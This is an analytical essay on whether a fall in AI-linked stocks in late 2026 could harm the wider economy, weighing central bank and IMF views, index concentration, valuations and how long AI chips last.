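On 10 November, before the worst of the selling, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden called the fall in AI stocks orderly and not a pressing concern, according to Sina's *英国央行副行长：近期AI股抛售有序 暂不构成紧迫风险* (2026). Afterwards, the Bank's committee still judged that spillovers to other markets had been limited, but it found that some hedge funds, which invest for wealthy clients and institutions, often with borrowed money, had made the moves larger by cutting their borrowing. The Bank also said that "in a more severe shock"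 losses on shares could force investors to sell government bonds as well, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

That is a reasonable reading, but also a convenient one for the Bank, because it lets the Bank treat a mild episode as a preview of a severe one. The autumn decline was too small to test Gopinath's estimate. Using Chinn's figure for household holdings, the 11.6% fall in the main index implies a loss of about $6 trillion, less than a third of the loss Gopinath imagined.

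Baker (2026) welcomed the falls in *The AI Bubble*, a post of 23 November. He argued that a bubble sends money to the wrong places and does more harm the longer it lasts, so it is better for it to burst now than a year from now. He expected people with retirement savings in index funds to lose heavily, along with pension funds and perhaps holders of insurance annuities. He had thought the hyperscalers might come through without much damage, since canceling data centers would save them money, but he conceded that the 10.3% fall in Alphabet's share price in a week undermined this view.

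Gopinath has not softened either. Speaking two weeks before the low, she said a large correction could take US growth to zero or below.

### What would have to be true

For a fall in AI stocks to do the damage these writers describe, several things have to hold:

1. The fall is deep and lasts long enough for people to believe it. Few households change their spending over a bad fortnight.
2. Losses spread well beyond AI companies, or AI companies make up so much of the market that they needn't.
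3. Households cut spending by something like three cents for each dollar they lose, including the wealthy ones who own most of the shares.
4. Losses on AI debt land on lenders that cannot absorb them, and those lenders then cut credit to everyone else.
5. The Federal Reserve and the government respond late or weakly.

The recession Gopinath describes depends on the first three and the fifth. Her calculations don't include bank failures or unpaid loans, so they would hold even if every data center lender were unharmed. The Bank of England and the IMF worry more about the fourth, and their case could hold even if households barely changed their spending. Anyone who claims a crash would be harmless therefore has to answer both arguments. If both are right, the damage would be worse than either implies, because lenders would be cutting credit to businesses that were already losing customers.

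## The views that the damage would be limited

Many people accept that AI stocks could fall a long way but still expect limited harm. Some argue that the companies at the center of the boom earn a great deal and have paid for much of the building themselves, so a fall would mostly hurt their shareholders (the earnings view). Others concede that companies are building too much and that many investors will lose their money, but expect the technology and much of the infrastructure to survive for others to use (the productive-bubble view). The earnings view concerns the year or two after a crash, and the productive-bubble view mostly concerns the decades after that.

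### Companies with earnings

On 29 October 2025 a reporter asked Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, how much a sudden contraction in technology investment would worry him and what he had learned from the 1990s. Powell replied that the highly valued companies of 2025 had earnings, whereas the dot-coms were "ideas rather than companies," according to MNI's *Fed Oct2025 Press Conference Rough Transcript* (2025). He added that consumer spending was a much bigger part of the economy than AI. When another reporter asked whether shares were overvalued, he declined to judge. He said the Fed's job was to ask whether the financial system could withstand a shock, and he pointed to well-capitalized banks and manageable household debts.

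Powell also thought that interest rates had little effect on data center construction. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that companies build data centers on a longer-run judgment that AI will raise productivity. If so, a rise in rates would not stop construction, and a cut would do little to revive it after a crash.

Powell's answer is weakest on consumer spending, which he was counting on to outweigh AI. At the same press conference, he said that this spending "may be mostly higher-end consumers," who own most of the shares. Gopinath expects a crash to hit consumer spending hardest.

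Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, made the case more fully three weeks later in a Cleveland speech, *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability* (Jefferson 2025). He said AI-related shares had risen almost as fast since 2022 as dot-com shares did between 1996 and 1999, when they gained more than 200%. But he also saw three differences: AI companies mostly had established and growing profits, their price-earnings ratios were well below the dot-com peak, and investors' enthusiasm was more selective. There were about 50 listed AI companies, against more than 1,000 dot-coms in a period when simply adding "dot-com" to a company's name could lift its share price. He concluded that a replay of the late 1990s was "less likely."

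The comparison of 50 with 1,000 is less reliable than it looks. The 50 come from a single exchange-traded fund that picks companies expected to sell AI products and services to other firms. Jefferson himself noted that many private companies now call themselves AI companies and that private markets may hide how keen investors are to fund them.

The argument from profits is stronger, but profits can disappear when customers stop buying. Cisco, which made the equipment that ran the early internet, was solidly profitable in 2000. Its shares then lost more than 80% of their value, and it reported a loss the following year because its customers had stopped ordering. Nvidia is in a similar position because some of its buyers can pay only while investors or lenders keep funding them. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that current share prices depend on "very ambitious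 earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much underlying demand there is.

This does not refute Powell or Jefferson, who said that the present does not look like 1999. But the companies' current earnings do not rule out a crash, which would mean investors expect future earnings to be lower.

### "This is not financed by debt"

Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, gave the boldest version of the earnings view in a Reuters interview in October 2025. He saw many similarities with the 1990s, which the IMF put first among the risks to its forecast that month, and thought a dot-com-style crash was possible. But he did not expect it to become a financial crisis. Because AI investment was "not financed by debt," he reasoned, shareholders would lose money without necessarily damaging banks, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom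 may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*.

On this view, when a company builds with its own cash and the project fails, its owners lose money but no lender does. When it builds with borrowed money, the lender loses too, and may then cut off borrowers who have nothing to do with AI. That is roughly what happened after the US housing bubble, and it made the 2008 downturn much worse than the one in 2001.

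Gourinchas also thought the boom was small. AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4% of US GDP since 2022, compared with a rise of 1.2% in the dot-com boom between 1995 and 2000. He thought a fall could still cause wider trouble indirectly, if frightened investors also sold other assets and put pressure on investment funds and other non-bank lenders.

Gourinchas was ruling out a repeat of 2008, but not a milder recession. Losses from the dot-com crash also fell mainly on shareholders, and a shallow US recession still followed in 2001. The recession Gopinath describes would not require a banking crisis, so she and Gourinchas could both be right.

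### What the Fed and the IMF said a year later

The claim about debt aged badly. By January 2026 the IMF was writing that "debt financing is becoming more prevalent," in the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech Driven Boom* (2026). It also found that information technology investment had reached a share of GDP broadly similar to that of the dot-com years. (Gourinchas had compared how much investment had risen, not its level, so the two statements don't strictly conflict.)

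The IMF gave the earnings view some support, estimating that US shares in general were only about half as overvalued as in the dot-com era. But it gave three reasons why the damage could still be substantial: a few AI-related companies drive the index, many important AI companies are unlisted and may be borrowing, and the stock market is far larger relative to the economy than it was in 2001.

| | Dot-com boom | AI boom | Source |
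|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the sector's share prices | More than 200%, 1996–1999 | Slightly slower, from 2022 to late 2025 | Jefferson |
| Rise in investment as a share of US GDP | 1.2%, 1995–2000 | Under 0.4%, from 2022 to late 2025 | BusinessWorld |
| Overvaluation of US shares | Twice today's | About half the dot-com level | IMF |
| US market value relative to GDP | 132% in 2001 | 226% in January 2026 | IMF |

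The differences in the last two rows largely offset each other. If shares are half as overvalued but the market is 1.7 times as large relative to GDP, a return to fair value would destroy about 85% as much wealth, relative to the economy, as it did last time. Because the market had already fallen from its peak by 2001, the true figure is probably somewhat lower, but still more than half.

The IMF estimated that the damage would be modest. In its scenario of a moderate correction in AI stocks, combined with tighter credit, global growth would be 0.4 points lower than the forecast 3.3%. The IMF warned that the loss would be greater if shares fell further and technology investment dropped sharply.

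Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reported that by October 2026 the IMF was warning about rising debt, including borrowing for AI. Yet the IMF still forecast US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, even though it assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate. It evidently thinks the economy could withstand a gentle end to the boom. The IMF also said that AI was offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil and gas, so an abrupt end would remove that help at a bad time.

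The Fed also became more concerned. Jefferson had warned in November 2025 that AI companies might be borrowing more and that losses could grow if they did. In its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026, the Fed said that strong cash flows had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow until this year, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The Fed also compared the data center boom with the telecom boom of the 1990s. This is less favorable to AI than Jefferson's comparison with the dot-coms, because many telecom companies went bankrupt.

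Two other Fed officials were blunter that month. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said that disappointing returns on AI could trigger a large stock market correction (EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026)). Governor Michael Barr said that obligations missing from AI companies' balance sheets could magnify losses (EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026)).

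The Fed's survey of market contacts shows how quickly opinion changed outside the institution.

| Survey | Contacts who named AI as a major risk |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 9% |
| Autumn 2025 | 30% |
| Spring 2026 | 50% |
| Autumn 2026 | 87% |

The samples are small, and the last figure represents only 20 of 23 people. The subject has also widened. In 2025 the contacts worried about investors losing faith in AI, while Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists cyberattacks and complex financing among their recent concerns. The trouble at Nvidia cannot explain the jump, because the contacts answered in September and October.

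Two parts of the earnings view have held up. The Fed still calls the banking system sound and resilient, and companies have continued to make profits. According to Yicai's summary of the Fed's report, the main index's price relative to expected profits fell over the past year because expected profits rose, though valuations remain high.

The Fed has also made a newer argument for limited damage. Large technology companies now guarantee, invest in or sign long leases with many smaller companies that build data centers. 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, a Hong Kong report on the Fed's findings, explains that in a downturn the large companies could absorb the smaller ones' losses and so protect the wider financial system. The Fed added that the large companies would then be exposed to far greater losses than their balance sheets suggest.

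The hyperscalers' free cash flow is shrinking, but they could restore much of it by building less. This would help them absorb losses and keep a crash from spreading to the banks, partly by shifting the losses to their suppliers.

### Overbuilding that leaves something behind

In October 2025, Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed saw few signs of a financial bubble and was reassured that big, stable companies were paying for the boom. She added that even if investors don't get the returns they hope for, the boom "leaves us with something productive," as the dot-com bust left the internet (Axios' *SF Fed's Mary Daly says AI bubble not immediate risk to financial stability* (2025)). This second argument could hold even if the first failed.

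The best-known theory behind the second argument comes from the economist Carlota Perez. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including railways, mass production and computing. Each begins with an installation period, when investors chasing quick gains pour money into the new technology, build too much and bid up prices. A crash follows. If governments and businesses then adapt, a deployment period of several decades begins, in which the technology spreads through the whole economy and benefits far more people.

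Perez's work is a poor reason for calm about bubbles, though it is often cited as one. She places the crash of 1929 between the installation and deployment periods of the age of mass production, and the Great Depression and a world war came before the prosperity. Her deployment periods also depend on political reform, which is not guaranteed to come quickly. She has also argued that AI belongs to the computing revolution that began in the 1970s. If so, an AI crash would not necessarily lead to a new golden age.

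Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, put the view more simply at a conference in Turin in October 2025. He called the AI boom an industrial bubble, as opposed to a financial bubble like the one that burst in 2008. His example was biotechnology in the 1990s, when many companies failed but some of their drugs went on to save lives. Bezos has a large stake in whether this is true, since Amazon has the biggest building plan of the four hyperscalers, but the distinction is reasonable because an industrial bubble, unlike a housing bubble, can leave behind new inventions.

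Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber go further in *Boom* (2024) and argue that some bubbles are useful while they last. A company will build power plants for AI only if it expects others to build the chips, and the chipmaker needs to expect customers. Shared excitement gets them all to invest at once, which might never happen in a cautious market. Their examples include the Apollo program and the long race to make computer chips smaller. They distinguish bets on a radically different future from bets on more of the same, such as mortgage lending before 2008.

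This argument also gives a reason to worry about a crash. If a bubble is valuable because it gets everyone to invest together, a crash destroys that value too. A half-finished power plant, for example, loses its purpose when its customers cancel.

### Railways, fiber and chips

People who argue that a bubble can be productive usually cite the railways and the fiber-optic cables laid in the 1990s. Both lasted longer than the companies that paid for them. After the telecom crash, much of the new fiber lay unused, and new owners bought it for a fraction of what it had cost to lay. Fiber deteriorates slowly, and engineers can raise a cable's capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, without digging it up. When YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007, cheap capacity was already available.

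The same history supports a more pessimistic conclusion. The US railroad boom ended in the Panic of 1873, and the National Bureau of Economic Research dates the contraction that followed at more than five years, the longest on its list. According to a column in Capital Ethiopia (2026), railways and the internet transformed the world but still wiped out shareholders and creditors, because investment had outrun any plausible near-term return. A data center can be heavily used and still not earn enough to repay its loans, since AI revenue is uncertain and repayment dates are fixed.

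The productive-bubble view, even if it is entirely right about railways, doesn't answer Gopinath or the Bank of England, because they are asking what happens to spending and credit in the years after a crash. The benefits of rail freight in 1900 did little for families that had lost their savings in 1873.

AI chips also don't last as long as railway track. Companies replace them within years, partly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Fiber laid in 2000 could still be used when demand grew later, but a chip bought in 2026 will be old by the early 2030s, whether or not anyone has found a use for it. People disagree about how long chips last, and the answer matters a great deal to companies' reported profits.

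Defenders of the view reply that the money also buys land, buildings, power lines and substations, which last for decades. So do software and skills, if people keep using them. As an invented example, suppose that $60 of every $100 goes on chips and other computing equipment that lasts six years, and $40 on buildings and power supplies that last thirty. If everything wears out evenly, $10 of the equipment and about $33 of the rest remain after five years, or $43 in all. If the whole $100 had gone on something that lasts thirty years, like a cable, about $83 would remain.

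That is much less than fiber left behind, but it is still a lot of infrastructure. Some of it may also be in the wrong place. A substation near a city can serve homes and factories, but a very large one beside an empty data center in the countryside may have no other customer nearby.

The strongest part of the reply is that a trained AI model is a file, which doesn't wear out. If a lab went bankrupt, its creditors could sell the model to a company that would run it on cheap secondhand chips, and models that anyone can download would still be available. The benefits to users could be large, but they would come quickly, while the chips still worked, rather than build up over twenty years as the benefits of fiber did.

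Much of the fiber was also unused when the telecom companies failed. Customers, by contrast, are already paying for AI computing, and the cloud companies' revenue is growing fast. This makes data centers less likely to stand empty after a crash, though their owners might still not get their money back.

### Telling the two views apart

The earnings view and the productive-bubble view lead to different expectations about what would follow a long fall in AI stocks.

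| | Earnings view | Productive-bubble view |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Fall until they match profits, then settle | Many companies go to zero |
| Building | Continues, perhaps more slowly | Stops for years while demand catches up |
| Cost of renting AI chips | Changes little | Collapses, because failed owners sell cheaply |
| Owners of the data centers | Mostly the same companies | New ones, who paid far less |
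| Evidence against it | Profits fall along with share prices | Owners scrap chips and abandon sites, and few people benefit |

The rental price of AI chips may be the most useful indicator, because it changes daily and companies can't adjust it with accounting choices. A steep drop while shares were falling would suggest overbuilding and seriously weaken the earnings view. It would not be proof, since rents on older chips fall anyway when better ones arrive.

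In autumn 2026, Nvidia's shares plunged within days of its record quarter, which is consistent with either a repricing or the start of a bust. The hyperscalers normally report their fourth-quarter results in late January and early February, along with their spending plans for the year ahead. If they cut those plans, it will be hard to defend the claim that data center spending depends on long-run judgments rather than market sentiment. If they keep them, that will lend some support to the earnings view but count little against the productive-bubble view, since companies in a bubble keep building until the money runs out.

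## How concentrated and how expensive AI stocks are

Almost everyone who argues about an AI crash assumes that AI-linked stocks are a very large part of the US market, and most assume that the stocks are expensive. Estimates of their share of the market vary by source. How expensive they are depends on which profits go into the calculation, and partly on how long an AI chip lasts.

### Measuring concentration

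An index of 500 companies can be much less diverse than it sounds. One measure of diversity is the effective number of stocks, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. If five companies each make up 20% of an index, the squared weights add up to 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, so the effective number is 1 / 0.20 = 5. If one company grows to 60% and the other four shrink to 10% each, the squared weights add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, and the effective number falls to 1 / 0.40 = 2.5. The index still holds five companies, but it is only about as diverse as an index of two or three equally weighted ones.

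The same calculation gives an upper limit on the effective number of companies in the main US index. According to Chase, the ten largest made up about 38% of the index's value in July 2026, more than in the dot-com era. If those ten were equal in size, and the others were equal to each other, the effective number would be about 66. The true figure is lower because sizes vary within each group.

The formula also treats every company as a separate bet, which is wrong for companies that depend on the same customers. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* describes how the gains spread in 2024 from chipmakers and hyperscalers to makers of memory chips, electrical equipment firms and some utilities, but all of these companies depend on the same round of data center spending. If the 41 companies on the best-known list of AI stocks always moved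 together, the effective number for the whole index would be about 4. They don't, so the true number in an AI crash lies somewhere between 4 and 66.

### Where the 49% figure comes from

On 13 November 2026, Scott (2026) wrote in *With AI Stocks Representing Half The S&P 500* that AI-related companies accounted for nearly 50% of the index, without saying who had counted them or how. Axios had used the same phrase ten months earlier in *What the stock market needs from the AI trade in 2026* (2026), also without listing the companies.

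The clearest source for the current figure is *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, a short post of 11 October by the market analyst Jim Bianco (2026). He counted 41 companies that together made up 48.68% of the index. By his reckoning, that share exceeds the peak of every earlier episode on a Bank of America chart of market concentration, except the nineteenth-century railroad boom.

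Bianco took his list from Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan. It contains 29 companies that work directly on AI, eight utilities that sell electricity and four makers of capital equipment. Cembalest had been using a list of this kind to show where the market's gains came from. In September 2025, his *The Blob* (Cembalest, 2025) credited AI stocks with 75% of the index's returns and 80% of its earnings growth since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Mon Guide Finance's *Wall Street : 42 valeurs d’IA portent les deux tiers de la hausse* (2026), a J.P. Morgan analysis dated 7 October 2026 found that 42 AI stocks had supplied about 67% of the index's returns, 58% of its earnings growth and 81% of the growth in its companies' spending on equipment and research since January 2024.

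A list of AI companies made during a boom will tend to include those that have already risen, so figures like 67% overstate how much an investor could have expected from AI in advance. Hindsight matters less for the 49%, which only measures the companies' share of today's index.

Other people count AI stocks differently, and the table shows how much this changes the results. The last column shows how far the index would fall if every company on the list fell by 30% and no other share moved.

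| Whose count | Date (2026) | Companies | Share of the index | Fall in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestBrokers, chips, hardware, cloud and AI models only | July | 33 | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| Goldman Sachs | April | – | nearly 45% | 13.5% |
| Bianco, using Cembalest's list | October | 41 | 48.7% | 14.6% |
| BestBrokers, all AI-linked companies | July | 218 | 62.0% | 18.6% |

The two BestBrokers rows come from a single study by a company that compares stockbrokers. *The $42 Trillion AI Economy* (Hoffman, 2026) sorts the whole index by each company's role in the AI economy and leaves out companies that only use AI, since nearly every large business now does. The *S&P 500 analysis* from Compare the Cloud gives the breakdown: 28 makers of chips and hardware account for 18.1% of the index, and five cloud and model companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, account for 17.2%. The Goldman Sachs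 figure appears in *AI Trade Risk* (Suresh, 2026), which puts the share at about 25% in 2022.

The narrowest count is probably the best guide to which stocks would fall first if companies stopped building data centers. Chips, hardware and clouds come to only about 35%, and a dozen utilities and equipment makers cannot plausibly supply most of the other 13 points in Cembalest's total. His 29 direct AI companies therefore almost certainly include a few giants whose main business is something else, and which would lose less if AI spending collapsed.

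### What a 30% fall would do to the index

If AI-linked stocks are 49% of an index and fall by 30% while the rest stay flat, the index falls by 0.49 × 30%, or 14.7%. That is a correction but not a bear market, which would take a 20% fall. AI stocks would have to lose about 41% to cause that on their own.

Even if all 41 companies became worthless, the index would lose only 49%, roughly what it lost between 2000 and 2002. A crash on the scale that Gita Gopinath described would therefore also require heavy falls in other shares, such as those of banks, drugmakers and supermarkets.

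The 14.7% figure assumes that the other shares stay flat, which is its main weakness. If they rose by 5% as investors moved their money, the index would lose about 12%, and if they fell by 10%, it would lose nearly 20%. Bianco found that the six-month correlation between the two halves of the index had turned slightly negative, meaning that one half tended to rise when the other fell. That pattern broke down midway through the autumn sell-off, so a correlation from calm months is a poor guide to how the two halves would move in a panic.

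Much of the rest of the index was already weak. On 25 September, the index was within 1% of its record high, but nearly 60% of its companies were in a bear market, trading more than 20% below their own highs, according to Mon Guide Finance. Those companies may have less far to fall because they missed the boom.

Nvidia lost about $2.7 trillion in market value between its October peak and 20 November. Hoffman's figures imply that the index was worth about $68 trillion in July, and it was probably near $70 trillion at its record. Nvidia alone therefore caused nearly 4 percentage points of the index's 11.6% fall, or about a third.

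### How index funds pass the concentration on

A fund that tracks the main index holds each company in proportion to its weight in the index. Someone who puts $100 into such a fund, perhaps through a workplace pension, buys about $49 of shares in the 41 companies on Bianco's list. A saver who owns an index fund, a technology fund and a fund of large growing companies will hold many of the same shares in all three, and so may be less diversified than they think.

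The fund's managers don't have to buy more Nvidia when its price rises, because the shares they already own become a larger part of the fund. But the fund invests new savings at the new weights, so savers who join late in a boom put a larger share of their money into the stocks that have risen most. When savers withdraw money, the fund sells some of every holding, including companies that have nothing to do with AI.

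Professional managers who choose their own shares face similar pressure. Only about 30% of the companies in the index beat it over the past three years, so a manager who avoided the biggest AI stocks probably lagged the index. The safest way to keep clients is to hold the same stocks as the index.

S&P 500 index funds don't spread savers' money evenly across the AI industry. Segram (2026) points out in *The AI Trade the S&P 500 Didn't Own* that the index put passive investors mostly in the companies paying for data centers, and that Nvidia was the only giant among the sellers. Memory and equipment makers earned large returns but had small weights in the index. Index savers are therefore heavily invested in the companies that would be left with the data centers in a downturn.

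Index funds buy newly listed companies after a delay that depends on the index. Under the rules in force in 2025, a company had to trade for at least 12 months before joining the main US index, and to show a profit both in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. Anthropic listed in November 2026 after reporting a large net loss, so under those rules it would have to wait. Early in 2026, while the rocket company SpaceX was preparing to go public, Nasdaq proposed admitting a new company to the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days if it ranked among the index's 40 largest. SpaceX had just bought the AI lab xAI, so its shares carry some AI risk. Some funds that track the entire US market buy large new listings within about a week.

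A new company starts with a small weight in the main indexes, because they count only shares that the public can trade. At the midpoint of its proposed price range, Anthropic's whole offering came to about $61 billion. In an index worth $68 trillion, that would be about nine cents of a saver's $100. If the index counted every share, Anthropic would make up about $1.40 of the $100 at its mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion. Founders, staff and early investors usually have to wait about six months before selling. As they gain the right to sell, the company's weight rises and index funds have to buy more shares, whatever the price.

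### Price-earnings ratios now and in 2000

Analysts mostly use two versions of the price-earnings ratio. The forward ratio divides the share price by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. The cyclically adjusted ratio, developed by the economist Robert Shiller, divides it by average profit per share over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. The two can differ widely for a company whose profits have just jumped. Suppose the chipmaker with a $300 share price earned $10 a share last year, is expected to earn $15 over the next 12 months and averaged $4 over the past ten years, after inflation. Its forward ratio is 20, which is ordinary, but its cyclically adjusted ratio is 75, which is very high.

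| Measure for the main US index | Dot-com peak | Recent level |
|---|---|---|
| Forward ratio | 24 in 2000 | 22 at the start of 2026 |
| Cyclically adjusted ratio | 44 in December 1999 | About 40 in late 2025; still close to its peak in August 2026 |

The forward figures come from Goldman Sachs (2026), whose strategists warned that such a high ratio makes the possible fall larger if profits disappoint. The forward ratio has probably come down since. In August the Bundesbank's *Financial markets* (2026) found that expected profits had risen faster than share prices since the spring, and the Federal Reserve reported something similar in November. Share prices have also dropped since October.

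AI stocks are not much more expensive than the rest of the market relative to expected profit. In mid-2026 the investment bank Jefferies put them at about 25 times expected profit and called AI the cheapest sector to own in the US, according to Parameter. By comparison, Cisco traded at more than 100 times expected profit in March 2000. Mon Guide Finance reports that the gains of the big technology indexes since January 2024 have come mainly from rising profit forecasts. For the technology companies in the main US index, the price per dollar of expected profit has fallen.

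According to AdvisorAnalyst's summary, *Smothering Heights* (2026), Cembalest also defends the high prices by pointing out that large technology companies keep an unusually large share of their sales as profit, and that such companies usually command higher prices. This is a fair point, but it assumes the margins last. Many of these companies used to write software, which costs almost nothing to copy, but now they have to buy more data centers and chips to serve more customers.

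Interest rates make shares look even more expensive at today's prices. At 20 times expected profit, a $100 share earns $5 a year. A ten-year US government bond paid about the same on 4 December, with far less risk. Investors who pay more than 20 times expected profit get less profit today than the bond would pay them in interest, and are counting on growth to make up the difference.

### The growth that a price requires

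Buyers who pay a high ratio are betting on growth, so it is useful to calculate how much growth would justify a given price. The calculation requires assumptions about the return buyers want and the ratio at which the share will trade once its growth has slowed.

The chipmaker from the earlier example has a share price of $300 and $10 of profit per share. For buyers to earn 8% a year for ten years, the price has to reach $300 × 1.08¹⁰, or about $648. If they expect the share to trade at 18 times profit by then, that requires a profit of about $36 a share. Profit would have to grow to 3.6 times its current level in a decade, or about 13.7% a year. If it grows at 8% a year instead, it reaches about $21.60 a share and the share is worth about $389, so buyers earn about 2.6% a year.

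The table applies the same method to Nvidia, with the same 8% return and ratio of 18, over five years. At the pace of its latest quarter, Nvidia earns about $260 billion a year after tax, assuming it pays about a sixth of its operating profit in tax.

| | 6 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | Nearly $6 trillion | About $3 trillion |
| Price divided by yearly profit at the latest pace | 23 | 12 |
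| Market value needed in five years | $8.8 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
| Yearly profit needed by then | $490 billion | $245 billion |

Nvidia's profits had to nearly double to justify its October price. They did not have to grow to justify the price at the November low, and dividends and share buybacks would have further reduced the profits needed. So Nvidia was not expensive at that price relative to its present profits. Investors who sold at 12 times profit doubted either that the profits would last or, with regulators examining the accounts, that the figures were right.

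Whether Nvidia's profits last depends on its customers, whose own profits may fall short of what their spending requires. At the start of 2026, Goldman Sachs strategist Ben Snider estimated that if the big technology companies spent about $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, they would need yearly profits of more than $1 trillion to maintain the returns investors were used to (Fortune, 2026). Analysts expected profits of $450 billion for 2026. Snider thought it less and less likely that all of today's leaders would earn enough.

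Spending has since passed his figure. At Snider's ratio of two dollars of profit for each dollar invested, the four hyperscalers' plans for 2026 imply a profit target of nearly $1.5 trillion a year. Shareholders could accept lower returns, and companies this large could conceivably earn $1 trillion, but the target has risen by almost half in a year.

Jefferies' claim that AI stocks are cheap also depends on profits growing quickly. Jefferies divides the price-earnings ratio by the expected yearly growth of profits and gets 0.6. At a price-earnings ratio of 25, that implies profit growth of about 42% a year, which would nearly triple profits in three years. Such growth is possible, since Nvidia's revenue has just doubled in one year, but it leaves little room for a pause in orders.

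So far, profit growth has gone mostly to the companies that sell AI equipment. According to J.P. Morgan figures reported by Mon Guide Finance, profits at the 55 companies in the index that supply the AI industry have more than quadrupled since March 2023. Profits at the 190 companies that use AI most have grown by about 25%, slightly less than at companies that use it moderately. These customers must eventually gain enough from AI to pay for it, but their combined profits do not yet show that gain.

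### Why a correction may not need a bubble

In *The AI boom*, a post on the European Central Bank (ECB) blog dated 17 August 2026, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) argue that a correction is likely whether or not today's prices are rational. The five ECB economists speak for themselves and not for the bank. They took two explanations of past technology booms from published research and examined what each implies at today's high valuations, without building a forecasting model. They also used data on shareholdings to see who in the euro area would lose from a correction.

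The rational explanation comes from a 2009 paper by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi. It starts from the fact that uncertainty about growth can raise a share's price. Suppose a company will pay its owners $10 a share next year and they want an 8% annual return. If the payments are certain to grow by 4% a year forever, the share is worth $10 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04), or $250. Now suppose growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. The share would be worth $167 at the lower rate and $500 at the higher one, an average of $333. Expected growth is still 4%, but the price is a third higher because faster growth raises the share's value by more than slower growth lowers it. On this account, the 20-fold rise in Nvidia's share price since 2022 could have been rational.

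The price can then fall even if the technology works. At first a new technology is a small experiment, and investors can offset the risk by owning other things. As the whole economy adopts it, a failure would hurt every company at once, so investors can no longer spread the risk, and they demand a higher return. Suppose a share will pay $10 next year, its payments grow by 4% a year, and investors want a 7% return. The share is worth $10 ÷ (0.07 − 0.04), or $333. Adoption raises growth to 5%, but investors now want 10%, so the share is worth $10 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $200, a fall of 40%. The price would have held only if growth had also risen by three percentage points.

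In the more familiar, behavioral explanation, overconfident investors bid prices up too far, and prices drop, often by more, when confidence fades. The evidence for this in 2026 is mixed. The Decoder's *J.P. Morgan sees a pile of red flags in the AI market* lists heavy hedge fund bets on chips, rising lending to buyers of Korean shares, and rapid growth in funds that use borrowed money to multiply the daily moves of chip stocks. But Goldman Sachs found in early October that US hedge funds that bet both for and against shares had less money riding on a rising market than at almost any time in five years, and investors who expect prices to rise forever don't usually hedge that much.

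Andersson and colleagues support their claim with railways, electricity, radio and the internet, all of which went through a boom and a bust. People remember those cases partly because of the busts, so they can't show how often a new technology leads to a crash. The post gives no date or estimated size for a correction, and its chart of possible price paths is a sketch. They also concede that AI shares could end up well above today's level even after a correction. The autumn sell-off began less than two months after the post, which fits the argument, but a sell-off in 2029 would fit equally well because the argument has no date.

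According to the post, euro area households hold about €440 billion of US technology shares, much of it through cheap index-tracking funds, and buyers may not realize how concentrated these funds are. A 30% fall in the shares would cost those households about €130 billion. ECB (2026) found that investment funds are the largest euro area holders of US stocks, and Andersson and colleagues worry that withdrawals could force the funds to sell, pushing prices down and prompting more withdrawals.

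The rational explanation is also a reason to distrust the 14.7% figure. If the whole economy shares the risk, investors will demand a higher return on nearly every share, so the other half of the index will not stay flat.

### Profits from other companies' shares

A price-earnings ratio is only as reliable as its earnings figure, and some of the profits of 2026 came from rising share prices. In *U.S. earnings are exceptional. Stocks are playing catch-up*, Gupta and Roberts (2026) reported that profits in the main index grew by almost 52% in the second quarter. Without one-time investment gains at two of its largest companies, growth was about 32%. The two companies are probably Amazon and Alphabet, because both own stakes in Anthropic, whose valuation rose sharply at about that time.

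A gain like this is real to the owner of the shares, but it doesn't measure how well the owner's business is doing. It also makes shares look cheaper relative to profit. If last year's profit was $100, this year's is $152 with the gains and $132 without them, so an index priced at 22 times the larger figure is priced at about 25 times the smaller one. High share prices therefore produced part of the profit that seemed to justify them. When valuations fall, the same accounting rule subtracts from profit, as it did at Alphabet in the third quarter. There is a related doubt about revenue from sales between companies that finance one another.

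### How long a chip lasts

A company spreads a server's cost over the years it expects the server to last, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. Managers choose that lifespan, subject to their auditors' review. Suppose a cloud company spends $60 billion on AI servers and earns $20 billion a year from them after paying for power and staff.

| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation | Reported yearly profit |
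|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 4 years | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| 3 years | $20 billion | Zero |

The servers and the cash are the same in every row. If the servers last six years, the first row is right, and the company earns $60 billion over their life. If they are worthless after three years, a company that assumed six reports $30 billion of profit over those three years and then has to write off $30 billion at once. It has earned nothing in total, but investors have paid share prices that assumed it was profitable.

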